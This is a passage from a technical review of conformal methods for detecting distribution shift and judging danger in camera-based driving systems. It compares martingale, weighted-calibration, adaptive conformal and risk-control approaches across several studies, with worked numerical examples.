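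They suggest adding observations in randomly shuffled batches when the data arrive in a meaningful order. Shuffling ten frames of the same lorry does not help, so a batch would have to span many scenes, and the monitor would have to wait for all of them. Capuccini and Pai had used a shuffling buffer in earlier work on e-scooters and found that it delayed detection considerably.

### Replacing the assumptions

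In the newest theoretical work, *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales*, Bhattacharyya and Ramdas (2026) shorten the delay but keep the strong assumption that observations (here, frames) are independent, with one unknown distribution before the change and another after it. They prove that the older rules can be very slow. The delay of a plain martingale can grow in proportion to the length of the normal period, and the delay of conformal CUSUM or Shiryaev–Roberts can grow with the square root of the required time between false alarms.

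Their remedy is to start a new set of bets at every observation, so some bets begin when the change occurs and carry no earlier losses. If the starting capitals add up to at most 1, the rule limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm. If every bet starts with a capital of 1, it limits the average frequency of false alarms instead, and the probability of one within $m$ frames is at most $m/c$. For a ten-minute drive and $c$ = 1.2 million, that limit is 1%. In a simulation where normally distributed data shifted by 1.2 standard deviations, the plain martingale took up to about 350 times as long as the new method to detect the change.

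For late changes, the delay approaches $\ln c$ divided by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas prove that no method can do better in this limit. For a bell curve that shifts by $d$ standard deviations, the divergence is $d^2/2$. With $c$ = 1.2 million, detecting dense fog that raises scores by two standard deviations would take about 7 frames, and detecting haze that raises them by half a standard deviation would take about 112 frames, or 5.6 seconds. These figures assume independent frames, so detection would take longer in real video.

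Weighted calibration replaces exchangeability itself. In *Adaptive Conformal Anomaly Detection with Time Series Foundation Models for Signal Monitoring*, Martinez Gil, O'Donncha and colleagues (2026) monitor industrial signals and give each earlier score a weight $w_i$ between 0 and 1, with more weight for scores that resemble the present. The false-alarm rate at each time step is then at most

$$a + \frac{\sum_i w_i d_i}{1 + \sum_i w_i}.$$

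Here $d_i$ measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much the joint distribution of the scores changes when the new score and the $i$-th swap places. For exchangeable data, every $d_i$ is zero. If the weights add up to 99 and every $d_i$ is 0.1, the bound rises from the nominal 1% to 10.9%. Nobody can measure the $d_i$ from a recording, and for a video frame and a calibration frame from another scene they may be close to 1, which would make the bound worthless.

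Weighting also increases the amount of data needed. The smallest usable level is $1/(1+\sum_i w_i)$, so a 1% level needs weights that add up to at least 99. One common scheme multiplies the weight by a constant factor for each step into the past. With a factor of 0.99, the weights add up to about 100, but at 20 frames a second, foggy frames would hold 63% of the weight after five seconds of fog, and the detector would quickly begin to classify the fog as normal.

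*WATCH* (2025) combines weighted p-values with martingales. It tests a hypothesis that allows certain shifts, rather than the hypothesis that the data are exchangeable, so the monitor adapts to mild changes and raises an alarm only for severe ones. Someone still has to decide which changes are harmless for the driving network.

Engineers can restart calibration after a change if they know its date. Li (2026), in *Announced Breaks Separate Conformal Reliability from Frequency Calibration*, assumes a stable distribution only between announced dates. After Australia's electricity market changed its settlement rules, forecast intervals meant to cover 90% of outcomes covered 51.5% over the next 400 days. Replacing a car's camera is a similar break. After a restart, the coverage error shrinks with the square root of the number of new scores, and a drive-level threshold of 1% would need 99 new drives.

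### Data, delay and sensitivity

The table compares the methods for ten-minute drives at 20 frames a second.

| Method | Assumption about normal driving | Limit on false alarms | Data for the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest value per drive | Drives are exchangeable | 1% of drives | 99 drives |
| Functional band | Drives are exchangeable | 1% of drives | 99 drives, plus more for the average curve |
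| Conformal CUSUM or Shiryaev–Roberts | Frames are exchangeable | One in 16.7 hours on average | None beyond the scores behind the p-values |
| New bets at every frame (Bhattacharyya and Ramdas) | Frames are independent | One in 16.7 hours on average | None beyond the scores behind the p-values |
| Weighted calibration | Departures from exchangeability are small | 1% of frames plus an unknown penalty | Weights that add up to at least 99 |

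Only the two drive-level methods account for correlation within a drive without estimating it. The alarm sounds as soon as the statistic crosses the threshold, so these methods add no delay of their own, but a high threshold takes longer to reach.

If frames were independent, the stricter limit would reduce sensitivity only slightly. The ten-frame average from the opening example detected dense fog 98% of the time at one false alarm an hour, and would still detect it 94% of the time at 0.06 an hour. On a real road, though, the strangest normal scene sets the threshold. Suppose the three highest peaks among the 99 calibration drives come from drives through tunnels. At a 1% level, fog has to look stranger than all three tunnels to raise an alarm. At 5%, the threshold drops to the fifth-highest peak, so the detector can notice fainter fog, but it also raises alarms in tunnels like these, and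 the overall rate can reach 0.3 false alarms an hour.

Engineers can also gain sensitivity with a statistic that stays low in normal driving. Capuccini and Pai's running average starts from the typical sober score and moves away only as evidence accumulates. When they removed this starting value, random fluctuations in the first seconds raised the average's peaks in sober drives, and therefore the threshold, and detection at the higher alcohol level fell from 91% to 63%. When they instead tripled the starting value's weight, detection was 85% and the median alarm came after 33 seconds rather than 25.

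## From detecting a shift to judging the danger, 2022 to 2026

An out-of-distribution alarm means that recent images look unlike normal driving. The danger to the car also depends on whether the driving network makes larger errors on such images and whether those errors bring the car too close to something. In the 2020 steering experiment, 36 of the 105 drives that raised an alarm ended without a crash. Several groups have therefore built monitors that measure errors or danger directly. These monitors need information that a camera monitor does not, such as true labels or the exact positions of obstacles.

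### A pole that stays upright

Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025) argue in *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* that engineers who rely on OoD detection for safety wrongly treat every unfamiliar input as harmful. They know the approach well because their team includes all four researchers who developed the memory-based detector.

In their first example, a standard control exercise, a small network balances a pole on a moving cart by pushing the cart left or right. They changed the gravity, the pole's length or its mass, and ran 100 simulations for each setting. Many settings produced movements that were very unlikely under the training distribution, yet the pole stayed within 12 degrees of vertical and the cart stayed near the centre. On average, the network handled changes in mass, but it did worse as gravity increased. A detector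 that flags unlikely movements would not distinguish the harmless changes from the harmful ones.

### Forecasting the distance to a collision

Lin and colleagues monitor the safety requirement itself. In their two driving studies, the car has to stay at least a distance $c$ from every obstacle over the next five time steps. The safety margin is

$$\rho_t = \min_{t'}\,\min_i\; d(x_{t'}, o_i) - c,$$

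where $x_{t'}$ is the car's position at a future step, $o_i$ is the position of obstacle $i$, and $d$ is the distance between them. A negative margin means that the car will come too close. One network forecasts the next five positions from the last five, and the program computes a forecast margin $\hat\rho_t$ from them.

Since the forecast may be too optimistic, the monitor raises an alarm when $\hat\rho_t$ is below an allowance $C_t$. Five steps later the car knows the true margin, so it can record by how much the forecast was too high. The allowance is the $(1-\delta_t)$ quantile of these recorded errors. *Adaptive conformal prediction*, a method from 2021, adjusts $\delta_t$ after every step:

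$$\delta_{t+1} = \delta_t + \gamma(\delta - e_t).$$

Here $e_t$ is 1 if the latest error exceeded the allowance and 0 otherwise, $\delta$ is the target of 10%, and $\gamma$ is 0.005. Each miss makes the next allowance stricter, and each success relaxes it slightly.

Adding up the updates over $T$ steps shows that $\gamma$ times the number of misses equals $\gamma\delta T$ plus the total fall in $\delta_t$. That fall is limited because $\delta_t$ can drop only slightly below zero, where the allowance becomes infinite and no miss can occur. With these settings, the share of misses is therefore at most 10% plus $21/T$. The argument makes no assumption about the data, so the guarantee holds even when frames are correlated or the data shift.

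However, the guarantee allows a miss rate of 20.5% after 200 steps, the longest run in the first study. It also allows all the misses to occur just before a collision. $\delta_t$ drops from 0.1 to below zero only after 23 consecutive misses, while the forecast covers only the next five steps. The algorithm as printed also compares each forecast's error with the allowance used five steps later, so the bound does not strictly apply to the allowance used to decide whether to raise an alarm.

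The first study simulated a one-tenth-scale racing car that steered through a corridor using 21 lidar beams. The researchers removed beams or added noise to create OoD inputs. In the second study, a car trained on a race track with one other vehicle encountered up to five. The table gives recall (the share of violations that the monitor predicted), then precision (the share of alarms that were correct).

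| Monitor | Five lidar beams missing | Noisy lidar | Five other vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast without an allowance | 48%, 100% | 79%, 97% | 82%, 71% |
| Fixed conformal allowance | 56%, 85% | 90%, 79% | 90%, 67% |
| Adaptive allowance | 56%, 92% | 96%, 61% | 97%, 54% |
| Adaptive allowance, retrained forecaster | 94%, 76% | 98%, 79% | 98%, 59% |

The retrained monitor gave an average of 4.75 to 4.93 steps of warning, out of a possible five. But its forecaster was trained on runs with the same kind of fault. For the missing beams, retraining gave 80% of the weight to runs that ended in a crash. A car that loses five beams for the first time has only the adaptive allowance, which caught 56% of the violations.

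The small car also came too close to walls when all its beams were working. Familiar inputs can therefore be dangerous too, and an OoD detector is not designed to flag them. The forecast alone predicted 40% of the violations in these runs. The adaptive allowance raised this to 90%, but with a precision of 56%.

### The case for watching the camera

Lin and colleagues assume that the monitor knows the map, the car's own state and every obstacle's position without error, to keep safety monitoring separate from perception. This is reasonable in a study of forecasting, but in fog the car lacks accurate obstacle positions. In the 2020 braking example, heavy rain raised the distance error to almost 11 metres and the car braked too late. If the network placed the obstacle too far away, as the late braking suggests, a margin calculated from its estimate would have been up to 11 metres too large.

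A camera monitor doesn't need the true distance, a list of obstacles, or any labeling while the car is driving. It can also warn on an empty road, where there is no error to measure. A margin monitor with a five-step forecast warns only when a predicted position comes too close to an obstacle. One car could use both, with the camera monitor checking whether the perception network is working in familiar conditions and the margin monitor checking where the car is heading.

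### Testing for a harmful rise in errors

Engineers can also compare a network's outputs with the truth. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, propose an alarm that ignores any shift unless it raises the error rate by more than a chosen tolerance $\epsilon$. From labelled normal data, the program computes an upper confidence limit $U$ for the normal error rate. In operation it updates a lower confidence limit $L_t$ for the average error rate so far, each time a true label arrives, and raises an alarm when

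$$L_t > U + \epsilon.$$

The lower limit comes from martingale methods like those behind Ville's inequality, so it holds at all times simultaneously with a chosen probability. If each of the two limits has a 2.5% chance of being wrong, the probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%, however long the monitor runs. The error rate may drift in any way, but the labelled examples must be independent.

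In one of the simulations, 1,000 labelled normal examples left an uncertainty of about 2.5 percentage points in $U$, and the tolerance was 5 points. An alarm then requires proof that the error rate has risen 7.5 points above the measured rate. If the true rise is 12.5 points, a single test using a standard confidence limit (Hoeffding's inequality) needs about 740 new labels. Tighter limits reduce that number, while continuous testing increases it. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) gives an expected detection delay that depends inversely on how much the shift raises the loss, so mild harm takes longest to detect.

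In the image tests, the apparent severity of a change predicted errors poorly. Podkopaev and Ramdas added three levels of artificial fog to small photographs and monitored a classifier that returns a set of possible labels. Only the heaviest fog consistently made the set miss the true label more often than the tolerance allowed. On handwritten digits, the only consistently harmful change was moving the digit within the image, which people would probably consider the mildest change.

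They also tested conformal martingales, using scores calculated from true labels. The martingales behaved similarly whether a slow drift left the error rate acceptable or raised it substantially. A martingale measures how much the data have changed, and engineers cannot easily convert its value into lost accuracy. It also failed to grow when the data had shifted before monitoring began. The driving detectors avoid this problem because they compare every frame with a fixed calibration set of normal images.

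The main obstacle to using this on the road is getting labels. Lidar could supply the true distance to the car ahead, but a car with lidar could use that measurement directly for driving. People could label a sample of recordings afterwards, which would help a manufacturer monitoring a fleet over months but would be too late for a car entering a fog bank. Hundreds of labelled frames from one foggy drive would also violate the independence assumption.

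Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, reduce the number of true labels by letting a second model label the remaining data. In its simplest form, their estimate of the error rate is

$$\hat R = \hat R_{\text{synthetic, unlabelled}} + \left(\hat R_{\text{true, labelled}} - \hat R_{\text{synthetic, labelled}}\right).$$

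Suppose the second model's labels imply an error rate of 4% on 10,000 unlabelled frames. On 100 frames with true labels, the real error rate is 12%, but the second model's labels imply 5%. The corrected estimate is 4% + 12% − 5% = 11%. The correction removes the second model's bias on average, however bad that model is, but it requires some true labels in every round. According to Zhang and colleagues, methods without labels depend on hard-to-check assumptions about the deployed model's calibration, and they usually need many samples.

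### Ten predictors and a cautious controller

In *Safe, Out-of-Distribution-Adaptive MPC with Conformalized Neural Network Ensembles*, Contreras, Shorinwa and Schwager (2024) use a conformal alarm to change how a car drives. The alarm responds to unfamiliar pedestrian behaviour, not to weather. Their backup controller uses only information that a real car could have, unlike the simulator's autopilot in the 2021 switching experiment.

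Ten small networks each predict the pedestrian's next position from the last 14. Their predictions nearly coincide for familiar movements, because all ten learned from the same data, but spread out for unfamiliar ones. The nonconformity score is the variance of the ten predictions in the direction where they differ most. The controller plans around the average prediction while the score stays below the threshold. Above it, the controller ignores the predictions and avoids every point the pedestrian could reach at 4.5 metres per second. Two seconds ahead, those points form a circle with a nine-metre radius, which spans the 7.2-metre road, so the car usually has to wait.

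For calibration, the researchers took one random moment from each of 100 recorded pedestrian tracks. They set the threshold at the 97th-lowest score, for a nominal false-alarm rate of just under 4% per check. The rest of each track went into the training set, so the calibration scores are probably a little too low, as with shuffled video frames. The effect seems to have been small, since 12 of 270 checks (4.4%) on ten new normal tracks raised a false alarm.

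Each simulated run lasted 6.3 seconds. In ten runs the pedestrian crossed the road as recorded. In the other ten, the pedestrian turned after 1.3 seconds and ran straight at the car to force a collision. The combined system avoided a collision in all 20 runs, although ten attacks without a collision are compatible with a collision rate of up to 26% under attack. With the learned predictions alone, the car failed to avoid collisions in the attacks. The cautious controller alone avoided them but consistently failed to get the car to its goal.

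To measure the drawback, the researchers counted the runs that ended before the vehicle got past a normal pedestrian. The vehicle got past in 60% of normal runs with the combined system and in 70% with the predictions alone.

The alarm came at the third check after the pedestrian turned, about 0.6 seconds after the turn. The car started at 10 metres per second, on average 40 metres from the pedestrian, so they were about 27 metres apart at the turn. If the car had kept its speed, they would have approached each other at up to 14.5 metres per second, leaving about 1.3 seconds between the alarm and a collision. That was enough time in these runs, although the simulated car could also reverse.

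A second test applied the alarm to Trajectron++, a larger prediction network, using recordings from nuScenes. Here the 100 calibration scenes were separate from the training scenes. At a nominal rate of 4% per check, the detector flagged 869 of 6,230 normal pedestrians at least once (13.9%) and 211 of 230 artificially aggressive ones (91.7%). The normal pedestrians came from at most 750 scenes of 20 seconds each, or 4.2 hours of driving, so the detector wrongly flagged at least 200 pedestrians an hour, though some were probably in view at the same time. No controller acted on these alarms, so the test does not show how often the car would have stopped needlessly.

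### A budget for missed objects

In bad weather, an object detector can find more objects by accepting less certain detections. Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, choose how far to go with *conformal risk control*, which limits an average loss instead of a false-alarm rate. The loss is the share of objects in an image that the detector misses. For each kind of weather, the program picks the highest confidence threshold $\tau$ that satisfies

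$$\frac{n}{n+1}\hat R(\tau) + \frac{1}{n+1} \le \alpha,$$

where $\hat R(\tau)$ is the average loss on $n$ calibration images from that weather and $\alpha$ is the budget. With 128 foggy images and a budget of 20%, the detector may miss at most 19.4% of objects on the calibration images. The expected loss on a new foggy image is then at most 20%, provided that it is exchangeable with the calibration images.

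An unmodified detector, YOLOv8x, was tested on 889 photographs of traffic in fog, rain, sand and snow. With a separate threshold for each condition, it missed between 18.8% and 19.4% of objects on new images and made 1.6 to 6.2 false detections per image. With a single threshold for all conditions, it missed 25.1% of objects in fog. In a second collection, a threshold calibrated on clear days missed 28% to 36% of objects at night. Separate night thresholds brought the miss rate back within the permitted limit, but produced 43 to 117 false detections per image.

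Even when the guarantee holds, the detector may miss one object in five. Engineers cannot set a much stricter target, because the detector fails to find 11% to 18% of the objects at any usable threshold. The car must also identify the weather, and the researchers did not isolate fog when they tried to do this from camera images. Exchangeability within each category is as doubtful on the road as it is for the OoD detectors.

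To control the number of false detections, Taylor and colleagues propose a different rule, which needs no weather label. A second model estimates the probability $p$ that each detection is real, and the car keeps the detection if

$$p \ge \frac{1}{1+\lambda}.$$

The user sets $\lambda$, the number of false detections worth accepting to avoid one missed object. With $\lambda = 10$, the car keeps every detection with at least a 9.1% probability of being real. In fog, 17% of the detections near that cut-off were real. The model's probabilities were too low there, so the car would discard objects it should have kept. A guarantee on missed objects is planned for this rule but not yet in place.

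### After the alarm

The same rule could guide the response to an OoD alarm. In the earlier example with one foggy frame in a thousand, about 5% of the flagged frames were foggy. Slowing down at every flag is worthwhile if avoiding one missed hazard justifies at least 20 needless slowdowns. That many needless slowdowns may be acceptable if the car only eases off the accelerator, but probably not if it brakes in an emergency stop on a motorway, where the car behind may not stop in time.

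The time available depends mostly on speed and on who brakes. Suppose a car enters a fog bank at 30 metres per second, with a stationary car 100 metres inside it. The alarm takes 13 frames, as deep SVDD did in the braking tests at the fastest setting that gave no false alarms, and the car travels 20 metres in that time. If the car then brakes by itself at 8 m/s², it stops after another 56 metres, well short of the obstacle. If a driver has to brake and takes 1.5 seconds to react, the car needs 121 metres in total and hits the obstacle. At 20 metres per second, the driver would stop after 68 metres. Slowing down at the first weak evidence of fog therefore gives the driver a much better chance of stopping in time if a stronger alarm follows.

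Designers also have to decide what the driver sees. *AR-CP*, by Doula, Mühlhäuser and Sanchez Guinea, uses conformal prediction to mark uncertain objects on a windscreen display in bad weather or poor light. It computes a set of classes that contains the true one with a chosen probability, then displays the narrowest category that covers the whole set. If the set contains a car and a truck, the driver sees a symbol for a four-wheeled vehicle. The category is correct at least as often as the set, but it may be too broad to be useful. With one scoring method, the sets contained an average of six of the 11 possible classes at 90% coverage, and a set that includes both a pedestrian and a truck has no informative common category. In a virtual-reality study with 15 participants, Doula and colleagues report safer driving with a low mental load. The display cannot help with an object that the detector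 has missed.

None of these studies tested its monitor in a car on a public road. NHTSA's Tesla investigation concerns production cars, but there is no sign that Tesla's warning system uses conformal prediction, so the investigation is not evidence for or against conformal alarms in traffic.
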